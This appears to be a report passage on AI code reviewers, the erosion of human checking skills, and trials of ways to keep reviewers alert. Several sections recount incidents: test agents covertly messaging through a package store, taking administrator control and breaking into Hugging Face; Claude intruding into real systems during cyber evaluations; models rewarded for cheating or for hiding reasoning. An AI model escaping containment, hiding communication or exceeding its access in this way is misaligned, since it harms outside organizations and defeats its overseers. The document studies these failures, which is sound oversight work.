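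OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that the company's researchers had intervened at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

### AI code reviewers in daily use

Trębacz and colleagues report that developers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the comments from the company's AI code reviewer. The share is 53% when a person wrote the code and 46% when OpenAI's agent, Codex, wrote all of it. The researchers take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on AI-written code.

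The small gap may exist because the reviewer is less often right about Codex's code, or because people are less careful with code they didn't write. The first explanation has some support, because when the researchers tested the reviewer on faults that people had already confirmed, it found a smaller share of those in Codex's code. The same underlying model writes and reviews that code, so it may miss its own mistakes. The rate at which code authors act on comments can't show this, because it covers only faults that the reviewer mentioned.

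In a talk about the system, Trębacz said people at OpenAI were already starting to rely on the reviewer to verify their code. The team tracks how many faults still get through, and Trębacz described the problem as not very prominent so far. OpenAI has also seen fewer merged changes that later need a bug fix, though it gives no figure. Engineers may well be checking less while fewer faults escape, as in the numerical example where a tool reduced both.

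Trębacz also described several times when a comment on their own code seemed wrong but turned out to be right after an hour's investigation. Some of the 47% of comments that lead to no change are therefore probably about real faults that authors dismissed too quickly.

At Anthropic, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its own AI reviewer, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (also reported by InfoQ, 2026). These figures combine comments from people and the tool, so the total could be 54% even if the share with human comments had fallen from 16% to 5%. Anthropic could show whether people now comment less by publishing the human figure separately.

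Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings from Anthropic's code review tool as incorrect. The tool may be very accurate, but engineers who ignore a finding or accept it without checking also don't mark it as incorrect. The tool has had at least one clear success, when it flagged as critical a one-line change to a live service that would have stopped users from logging in. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. Anthropic sells the tool, so it has an interest in publicising such cases.

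Anthropic analyzed bugs that had caused past incidents on its website claude.ai and found that an automated review would have caught about a third of them before release. Engineers had already missed these bugs, so the figure measures what the tool adds to human checking. If 30 such bugs would otherwise cause incidents, the tool would catch about 10. That benefit disappears if engineers become less careful and let through 10 more bugs of similar severity that the tool also misses. Anthropic hasn't said whether its engineers have become less careful.

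### Models that help to test themselves

Laboratories also use models to build and check the tests of those same models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report published with the model) has a section on the integrity of its evaluations under time pressure. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis of the card, reports that Anthropic acknowledges there that engineers used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it, and that a misaligned model could influence its own results this way. The analysis argues that the company then largely dismissed the risk.

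Ordinary mistakes seem more likely than sabotage. An engineer in a hurry who asks a model to fix a crashing test may be satisfied once the test runs. In the example with the time limit, recording a blank for each slow reply would stop a crash but spoil the result.

By August 2026 Anthropic was also using a model to examine its safety claims. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review that month's risk report. Such a review may find errors that staff missed, but it would be less reassuring if people then checked the report less carefully themselves.

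Automated tests can also stop being useful because models score near the maximum, and a laboratory then has to rely on the judgement of people who know the model's work at first hand. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that most of the relevant tests had reached their limit by then, so Anthropic's argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

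### Warnings that people overruled

The clearest account of engineers disregarding an automated check is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Models learn by practising on thousands of automatically scored tasks, called training environments. Some are broken, and others let a model earn a high score by cheating, which can teach it to cheat elsewhere. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments, and a human reviewer decides whether each flag is correct. Anthropic found that reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

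These reviewers trusted a tool too little, which is the opposite of complacency about its output. Their decisions may still have seemed reasonable. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and that a monitor flags 90 of those along with 180 sound ones. A reviewer who dismisses every flag will be right two times out of three but will let through all 90 flawed environments that the monitor flagged. Anthropic doesn't give the real proportion of false alarms, but it plans to make the monitors more precise and tighten the rules for dismissing a flag.

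Workload probably contributed too. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. It had also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April the company stopped changing its environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks.

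OpenAI staff overruled a warning about agents taking a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. On June 27, 2026, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to agents using a store of software packages to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary.

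Eight days later, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package store. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. The agents found new routes, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet a month before the June alarm.

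The security tool worked, and the people who responded found the cause. They may have been less alarmed because the agents had been told to hack something, so an alert about hacking would have seemed normal. It's also easy to pick out the important warning afterwards. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff correctly dismissed that summer, so the case can't show whether they were careless in general.

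### Safeguards that people took for granted

OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in the package store, which even a very careful engineer might have missed. A gap in monitoring would have been easier to find. OpenAI used software to check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

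The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems while looking for a fictional target. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that ran the test environment, both believed this, but a configuration mistake had left the machines online.

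Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Each may have assumed, like Sagan's guards, that the other had checked the connection, although the report doesn't describe anyone's reasoning in that much detail. Anthropic does acknowledge that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

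Anthropic had also turned off its usual safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do without them. It says this is safe only when the environment is properly contained, so it justified removing some safeguards by its belief in another. That resembles risk compensation, though the decision would have been reasonable if the environment had been sealed. In August the company said that it had relied largely on containment when it needed several layers of defence.

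The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had found all three by the next day, so the evidence was easy to find once it looked. Before then, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts.

Published incidents are a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen, because they depend on who looks and who chooses to publish. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic has disclosed alarming details it didn't have to reveal. A laboratory that examined its records less thoroughly could appear more careful. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions themselves.

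## When handing over error detection erodes skill

Some of Anthropic's engineers fear that relying on Claude will make them lose the skills they need to check its work. The evidence for this worry is strongest for people who are still learning. In a randomized experiment, programmers who used an AI assistant while learning a new library understood the library less well afterwards than those who did not. The evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have is much less clear. After doctors in Poland started using AI on some days, they found fewer precancerous growths without it than they had before, but two other studies found no such decline.

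### Not learning, forgetting and not applying

Suppose a reviewer approves a change that lets any user read another user's files. The reviewer may never have learned to recognise this fault, or may have forgotten how after a scanner took over the job. Or they may still have the skill but not have used it because they assumed the scanner would catch anything serious. Depending on the cause, the reviewer might need teaching, practice or a reason to look.

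Researchers need different tests to tell whether people have failed to learn a skill, forgotten it, or stopped applying it. To find out whether a tool stops people learning, they can let some beginners learn with it and others without it, then test everyone without it. To measure forgetting, they can test experienced people without the tool before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with people who worked unaided throughout. If people have a skill but don't apply it when they use the tool, they will do worse with the tool than without it. Taib's mammogram readers did worse with the tool, so they seem to have had a skill they didn't fully use.

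People's results with a tool can't show whether they are learning or forgetting. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, which found that after ChatGPT's release, students did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered, while their unsupervised results improved.

Testing whether developers have lost skill requires taking the tool away, but doing poorly without it doesn't prove that they have. People used to waiting for a tool's warnings may keep searching half-heartedly for a while after it is gone. If they do much better once someone tells them a fault is present, they probably still know how to find it.

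### The practice that automation takes away

The best-known argument that automation erodes skill comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers often automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, then expect the same operators to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. But the operators no longer do the work that kept them competent. People find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, and they gain a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. These out-of-practice operators also need more skill than usual, because they take over when something has already gone wrong.

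The first supervisors of an automated plant had often run it by hand. Bainbridge warned that such plants relied on these supervisors' skills, which later operators couldn't be expected to have. Software teams may be in the same position if their senior engineers learned to debug before AI could do it for them.

The more faults a tool catches, the less practice reviewers get at finding them. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 changes a year, and 100 of them contain a serious fault. If a tool catches 90% of the faults and authors fix those before review, the reviewer has 10 left to find. If the tool catches 99%, the reviewer has one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

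### Learning a library with an AI assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when an AI helps them. The 52 participants were mostly freelance or professional developers, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had the instructions and web search, and half could also use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

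The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. (Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, although 4.15 points is about 15% of the total.) The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill people most need to check an AI's code. The AI group was slightly faster on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance, partly because some people spent several minutes composing their questions to the AI.

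Participants without AI may have learned more because they ran into more errors. The median participant without AI ran into three, compared with one in the AI group. Some were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, such as starting an operation without waiting for its result. People without AI had to work out what had gone wrong, and the quiz tested the same ideas. This fits the large gap in debugging, but the researchers can't confirm it because they didn't vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

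They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
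| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The last row is closest to handing over error detection, and those four people had the lowest scores and took the longest. But participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who understood little would have needed more help with debugging, so poor understanding may have come first. The groups are also tiny. The table suggests that asking for explanations helps people learn, but only an experiment that assigned people to each way of working could show it.

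People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it in, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than spending time on it.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap lasted or the AI group would have caught up the next time they used Trio. Participants also had no job that required them to know the library. The assistant could write code as well as check it. A tool that only checks code leaves people to write it and make their own mistakes, so it may harm their learning less. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to be more harmful than their chat assistant, because agents need even less involvement from the user.

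### Experienced doctors without their AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of the doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how this rate changed at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

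The study covered 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

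The doctors' working conditions also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra work might explain the result. The researchers had no records of how long doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

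The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own before they began using AI. That difference could be due to chance, but in an earlier trial the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else, such as workload or a different mix of patients, was lowering detection with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that trials may exaggerate AI's benefits because the doctors in them get worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison.

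The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The five women therefore accounted for about two thirds of the overall fall. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as would happen if those centres' earlier results had been partly luck.

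Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. In that case, the doctors would still have the skill but fail to apply it, and their performance might recover quickly if they knew that someone was checking their results.

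In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider such a shift harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. But the study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In a published reply, the Polish team described its study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

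The closest later test found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they had stopped. Across about 5,000 examinations, they recorded how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres wide:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
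|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a moderate loss but not one as large as the Polish study's main estimate. The less experienced group's result is harder to interpret because their last period came, on average, 17 months after their first, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden any harm from the AI.

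Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also left out the smallest growths. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so a measure that excluded small growths might have missed much of the decline there too.

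In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years at one centre where half the examination rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline. In those rooms, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the rest showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes this as reassuring but notes that developers of the AI were on the study team. As in Norway, general improvement over that time could have concealed a small loss of skill.

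### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors have. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots were a little rusty but could still fly by hand. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic controls off, yet most kept close to their assigned course, height and speed, and the group made few serious errors.

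The pilots found navigation much harder. All 16 had trained with the older radio equipment, but none still practised with it. Nearly all could tune in a radio station and fly to it, but many then lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misjudged by two nautical miles or more the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe height. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

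The pilots were also better at noticing faults than at dealing with them. The researchers made one altimeter give false readings and secretly disabled the system that would have warned of it. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they practised such failures in training did no better, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar ones.

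Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so they couldn't rule out that some pilots had never been good at diagnosing faults. An older experiment that they describe, by Mengelkoch and colleagues in 1971, had a baseline. The researchers trained pilots to a set standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots retained their physical control of the aircraft well but became significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

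The finding that thinking skills faded while physical skills held up partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected both to deteriorate. It also suggests that code review skills could fade, because reviewing code consists almost entirely of that kind of thinking. A developer who returns to coding after a year of supervising agents may write a loop as easily as ever but struggle to work out why a program fails only under heavy load.

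Supervising the automation closely might preserve these skills. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). These pilots may have lost the skill because they had stopped following what the navigation computer did on ordinary flights. But easily distracted pilots might navigate badly for that reason alone.

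### Checkers that teach

Tools can also teach people, depending on how much of the work they leave to the user. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Students given an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice, but then scored 17% lower than other students in an exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice results by 127% and caused no detectable loss in the exam.

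In another trial that Fan reviews, Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. The participants improved by almost one standard deviation. This AI is more like a code checker than a tutor that supplies answers is, because people made their own attempt before learning what was wrong with it. But empathy and debugging are very different skills, and feedback may help more with one than with the other.

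A scanner that explains why a line is dangerous and leaves the developer to fix it could teach in much the same way, whereas an agent that fixes the line without comment gives the developer nothing to learn from. In the experiments on code review and pair programming, one reminder helped people spot the same omission elsewhere, which may be a sign of such learning. Those effects appeared within a single session, so they don't show whether people would remember the lesson a month later.

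A company could test for lasting effects with its own records. It could pick a kind of fault, have the scanner explain it to some developers and silently repair it for others, and count how often each group made the same mistake in later drafts. It would need to use drafts the scanner hadn't yet checked, because developers who run it privately before submitting will appear to have stopped making mistakes. Even a clear improvement wouldn't show whether they had become better at finding faults the scanner can't detect.

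Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for longer-term effects in the records of 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, between 2018 and 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao measured how closely each person's practice fitted the pattern that AI help might produce, with more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a failure.

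After ChatGPT's release, users who fitted the pattern more closely generally improved more slowly. A fit one standard deviation closer was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. The link was not significant among people who had reached two elite competitions that ban AI in qualifying rounds and finals. Among those who started in the AI era and reached the university competition, people who shifted further towards the pattern had slightly better team scores.

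Yao thinks that the qualifying rounds screen out people who use AI to replace practice rather than support it. That is plausible, but very talented programmers might learn quickly however they practise. Someone who plans carefully before submitting a solution would fit the pattern too. The main effect is also small, so AI probably had not stopped most of these people from learning.

Skills learned with an AI tool can also last at work after the tool is gone. Yao cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of call-centre staff who used an AI assistant. When the assistant stopped working, they still handled chats faster than before they first used it. Autor and colleagues ran a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, in which senior lawyers who had used AI later did better without it than lawyers who had not. Junior lawyers who had used AI gained nothing on average, but more of them did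 either well or badly than in the comparison group. The AI may have taught some of them, while doing work that others needed to do themselves in order to learn.

### When erosion is likely, and when it matters

The engineers at greatest risk are probably new ones whose main job is to approve agents' changes after an AI reviewer has cleaned them up. They rarely see obvious faults to learn from and seldom debug anything. A fault that gets through may not surface for months, and an agent may then repair it before they hear of it. Without that feedback, they could approve changes for years and get no better at judging them. Senior engineers who still debug some code by hand and hear about every missed fault are at much less risk, although evidence from pilots suggests that even experts need to practise diagnosis.

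Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again. A scanner can find passwords left in code more reliably than a person can, and a team can check that it still works by regularly giving it a fake password to find. If the scanner breaks, the team can stop merging changes until someone repairs it. Bainbridge similarly argued that if an industrial process is simple and cheap to shut down, the automation can shut it down when something goes wrong, so nobody has to take over at short notice.

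Handing error detection to a tool works only if the team would notice that the tool had failed. Anthropic's classifier for biological risks was inactive on one system for almost a year before anyone found out. People also need to keep their skill at finding errors if they are supposed to catch what the tool misses, as when an AI reviewer checks a program's logic. And someone has to be able to recognise faults the tool failed to report in order to judge how good it is.

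A company doesn't need every engineer to have that last ability. A small group could keep in practice by working without the tool, then use what they find to test the tool. This group would matter most for automated audits of models, because an engineer who has only read the scores may not recognise a new kind of misbehaviour in a transcript.

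## Trials of ways to keep people checking

A few engineers can keep in practice by working without a tool, but most will have one running most of the time. Researchers have tried several ways to keep people alert while they use one, mainly with doctors and paid online participants. Some of these methods made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but often less likely to follow correct advice too. None of the trials tested whether working developers catch more of the faults a tool misses.

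### Reviewing before seeing the tool's findings

If reviewers read the code first, the tool's comments can't steer them towards particular lines, and an empty list can't reassure them.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI gave advice on three cases and was wrong about the last. Of the people who gave their own judgement first, 66% got that case right, compared with 37% of those who saw the advice first. But the first group's accuracy fell to 43% once they saw the advice and had to confirm or change their judgement. Of the 74 people in that group, 10 accepted the AI's wrong answer and 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. When the AI was right, seeing its advice first made people more accurate.

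Code review may preserve more of the benefit than tasks that require a single verdict, because a review can list several problems. A reviewer who has already written a comment about a missing permission check can keep it even if the tool doesn't mention the problem.

Experts who decide before seeing an AI's answer can also become stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing what an AI had flagged, and 11 saw the AI's results from the start. On the findings with the clearest answers, those who decided first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. Differences this small could be due to chance.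 Deciding first took no longer on average. However, the radiologists who did so changed only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) report a randomized trial in which 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a GPT-4 assistant. Doctors who saw the assistant's opinion before giving their own scored 85% overall, and those who saw it afterward scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. The first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The assistant alone did about as well as either group did with it, so anything that made doctors rely on it more would probably have raised their scores. We can therefore learn little from the trial about how well they would have caught its mistakes. Everett and colleagues also saw signs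 that the assistant drew on the doctors' answers when it went second, despite instructions to work independently. A company that wants two independent reviews would need to hide the person's comments from the tool as well.

Independent judgements can raise overall accuracy while letting more of the AI's mistakes through. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used ten existing datasets to compare ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. It needed the second person in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

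Reviewing code before seeing the AI's comments is so far only a recommendation, made by Tufano and colleagues after their experiment with GPT-4. If developers had reviewed the code first and then added GPT-4's correct comments, they would have caught at least as many planted defects as they did alone, and probably more, but they would also have spent time writing up faults that GPT-4 had already found. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes the same order for accountants, but leaves open whether it would reduce harmful reliance on AI or make accountants more likely to stick to a wrong first estimate.

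### Making people stop and think

Deciding before seeing the tool's answer is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people so that they think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic pauses serve the same purpose.

The best-known trial with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

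When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion right away chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI. The three forcing designs did about equally well, raising that 8% to 27% and closing a little less than half of the gap. Averaged over all the questions, though, people were no more accurate with the forcing designs than without them.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and participants who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses the review tool its developers prefer may therefore end up with one that makes them less careful.

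Researchers have yet to test a forced wait on developers, who would probably resist it. With a 30-second wait, someone who answers 60 permission prompts a day would spend half an hour waiting, and many Claude Code users already bypass the prompts. A company could require the wait only for commands that delete data or affect live systems.

### Planting faults

Airports insert fake threats into X-ray images, which makes targets more common and should make screeners less likely to miss the rare real ones. The software then tells the screener that the threat was fake, and the employer learns what share of the fake threats the screener caught.

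In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to reduce such misses in laboratory searches. Most failed, but a short burst of searches with many targets and immediate feedback on each answer worked. Afterwards, people remained readier to report a target, even when targets were rare and the feedback had stopped. However, people who report targets more readily also raise more false alarms.

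In code review, software could insert a fault into a correct code change and add it to a human reviewer's queue. To measure how many of the AI tool's misses the reviewer catches, it should insert only faults that the tool has missed. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 changes a year, 10 of which still contain a serious fault after the tool has run. Adding 40 changes with inserted faults would raise the share of faulty changes from 1% to about 5%. If the reviewer caught 20 of the 40, their true catch rate for such faults would probably be between 35% and 65%. If a team of ten caught 200 of 400, the range for the team's average would narrow to between 45% and 55%.

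That reviewer would also approve 20 seeded faults a year. A seeded fault is real code, unlike a fake weapon in an image, so the company needs software to stop it from being merged. That software could fail without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's classifier for biological risks did.

Planting faults can also damage trust. In 2021 maintainers of the Linux kernel banned contributions from the University of Minnesota, whose researchers had submitted deliberately flawed patches without the maintainers' consent to study code review. A company could ask its engineers first, but someone who spends an hour on a fake fault may still resent it, and others may start to dismiss odd code as a test.

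Showing that seeded faults make developers more careful would take a trial in which some teams received them for months and others did not.

### Letting people see the tool fail

Warning people that a tool is fallible may not be enough to keep them checking its work. Skitka's experimenters warned students that their aid could be wrong, but the students still followed most of its wrong instructions. Seeing a tool fail may persuade people more than a warning does.

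Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, and the rest were only warned that it could. In later use, those who had seen it fail checked significantly more of the information they needed to verify its advice. People still tended to check too little, and the experiment was too small to show reliably whether the training stopped anyone from following wrong advice.

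Training like this costs little, but its effect may fade, and people who see too many failures may stop trusting a good tool. A software company could give new reviewers a set of past changes in which its AI reviewer missed a serious fault. Developers discover some of the tool's failures without training, but others go unnoticed. This training also has not yet been tested on developers.

### Showing people how much they rely on a tool

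People may hand over more work than they realise. In August 2026, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026) had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic and then take a test without AI. Most could use an assistant while practising, which gave complete answers only if they asked for them. After each problem, some received a short message that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding.

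People who received these messages asked for the complete answer on 10 to 13% of problems, depending on the group, compared with 15 to 18% for those who didn't. They then scored 64 to 67% on the test, while the others scored 58 to 62%. The evidence for better scores is fairly weak because the 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. People who had practised without AI scored 65%, so the messages may have kept the assistant from lowering scores, but they didn't make practising with it better than practising without AI.

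Some participants earned more points for a correct answer if they had asked for less help. This incentive had no significant effect on how often they requested complete answers or on their test scores, but they used the assistant less overall and so received fewer hints.

The experiment measured learning, so it doesn't show that such messages would make anyone better at noticing a tool's mistakes. A coding agent could tell a developer, "You approved the last 40 commands in under two seconds each", but nobody has published a trial of this with developers. Maier's participants saw only about ten messages, and developers who saw many more might learn to ignore them, as they do with permission prompts.

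### Explanations and evidence

An explanation gives people something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 34 people with programming experience, about half of them working developers. Each person got recommendations from GPT-4o on nine real changes to a Python project and decided whether to accept each change.

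| What people saw | Trust, out of 5 | Agreed with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Recommendation, reasons and explanations attached to the code | 3.99 | 77% |

People's trust was highest with full explanations, but they followed the recommendation more often when they saw only the reasons. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gave people more to question. Questioning would be useful if the AI were sometimes wrong, but every recommendation matched the project's actual decision, so each disagreement counted as a mistake and the experiment can't show whether explanations help people notice bad advice. The difference between the last two rows was also not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a flaw in how the software assigned tasks may have affected the results. The full explanations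 added an average of 473 words per change, but people didn't take significantly longer to decide.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that persuasive explanations could lead people to defer to an AI assistant every time. Researchers at the company tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). They asked online workers to judge whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate, and varied what an assistant showed them. The main results cover the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about.

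Workers who saw only search results and quotations from web pages were right 79% of the time when the assistant's verdict was right, up from 71% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided workers. Also showing them the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, leaving no significant overall gain.

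The most helpful kind of assistance also changed as the workers gained experience. In a later round, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them everything, including the assistant's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

An AI code reviewer could similarly show an input that makes a function fail, or list every place that calls the function, and let the developer judge the code. Developers would have to do more of the work themselves, and researchers would need to test whether they use such evidence well. This approach would help only with faults the tool had at least partly detected, since it would have no evidence to show for the others.

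### Rotating reviewers and auditing streaks

The precautions that Yu and colleagues suggested against habituation, rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, are proposals without trials.

Rotating reviewers between projects might interrupt a habit, but a reviewer used to AI-written code will probably see more of it on the next project. The new reviewer will also know less about the code, which could make them miss more faults than their fresh attention helps them catch.

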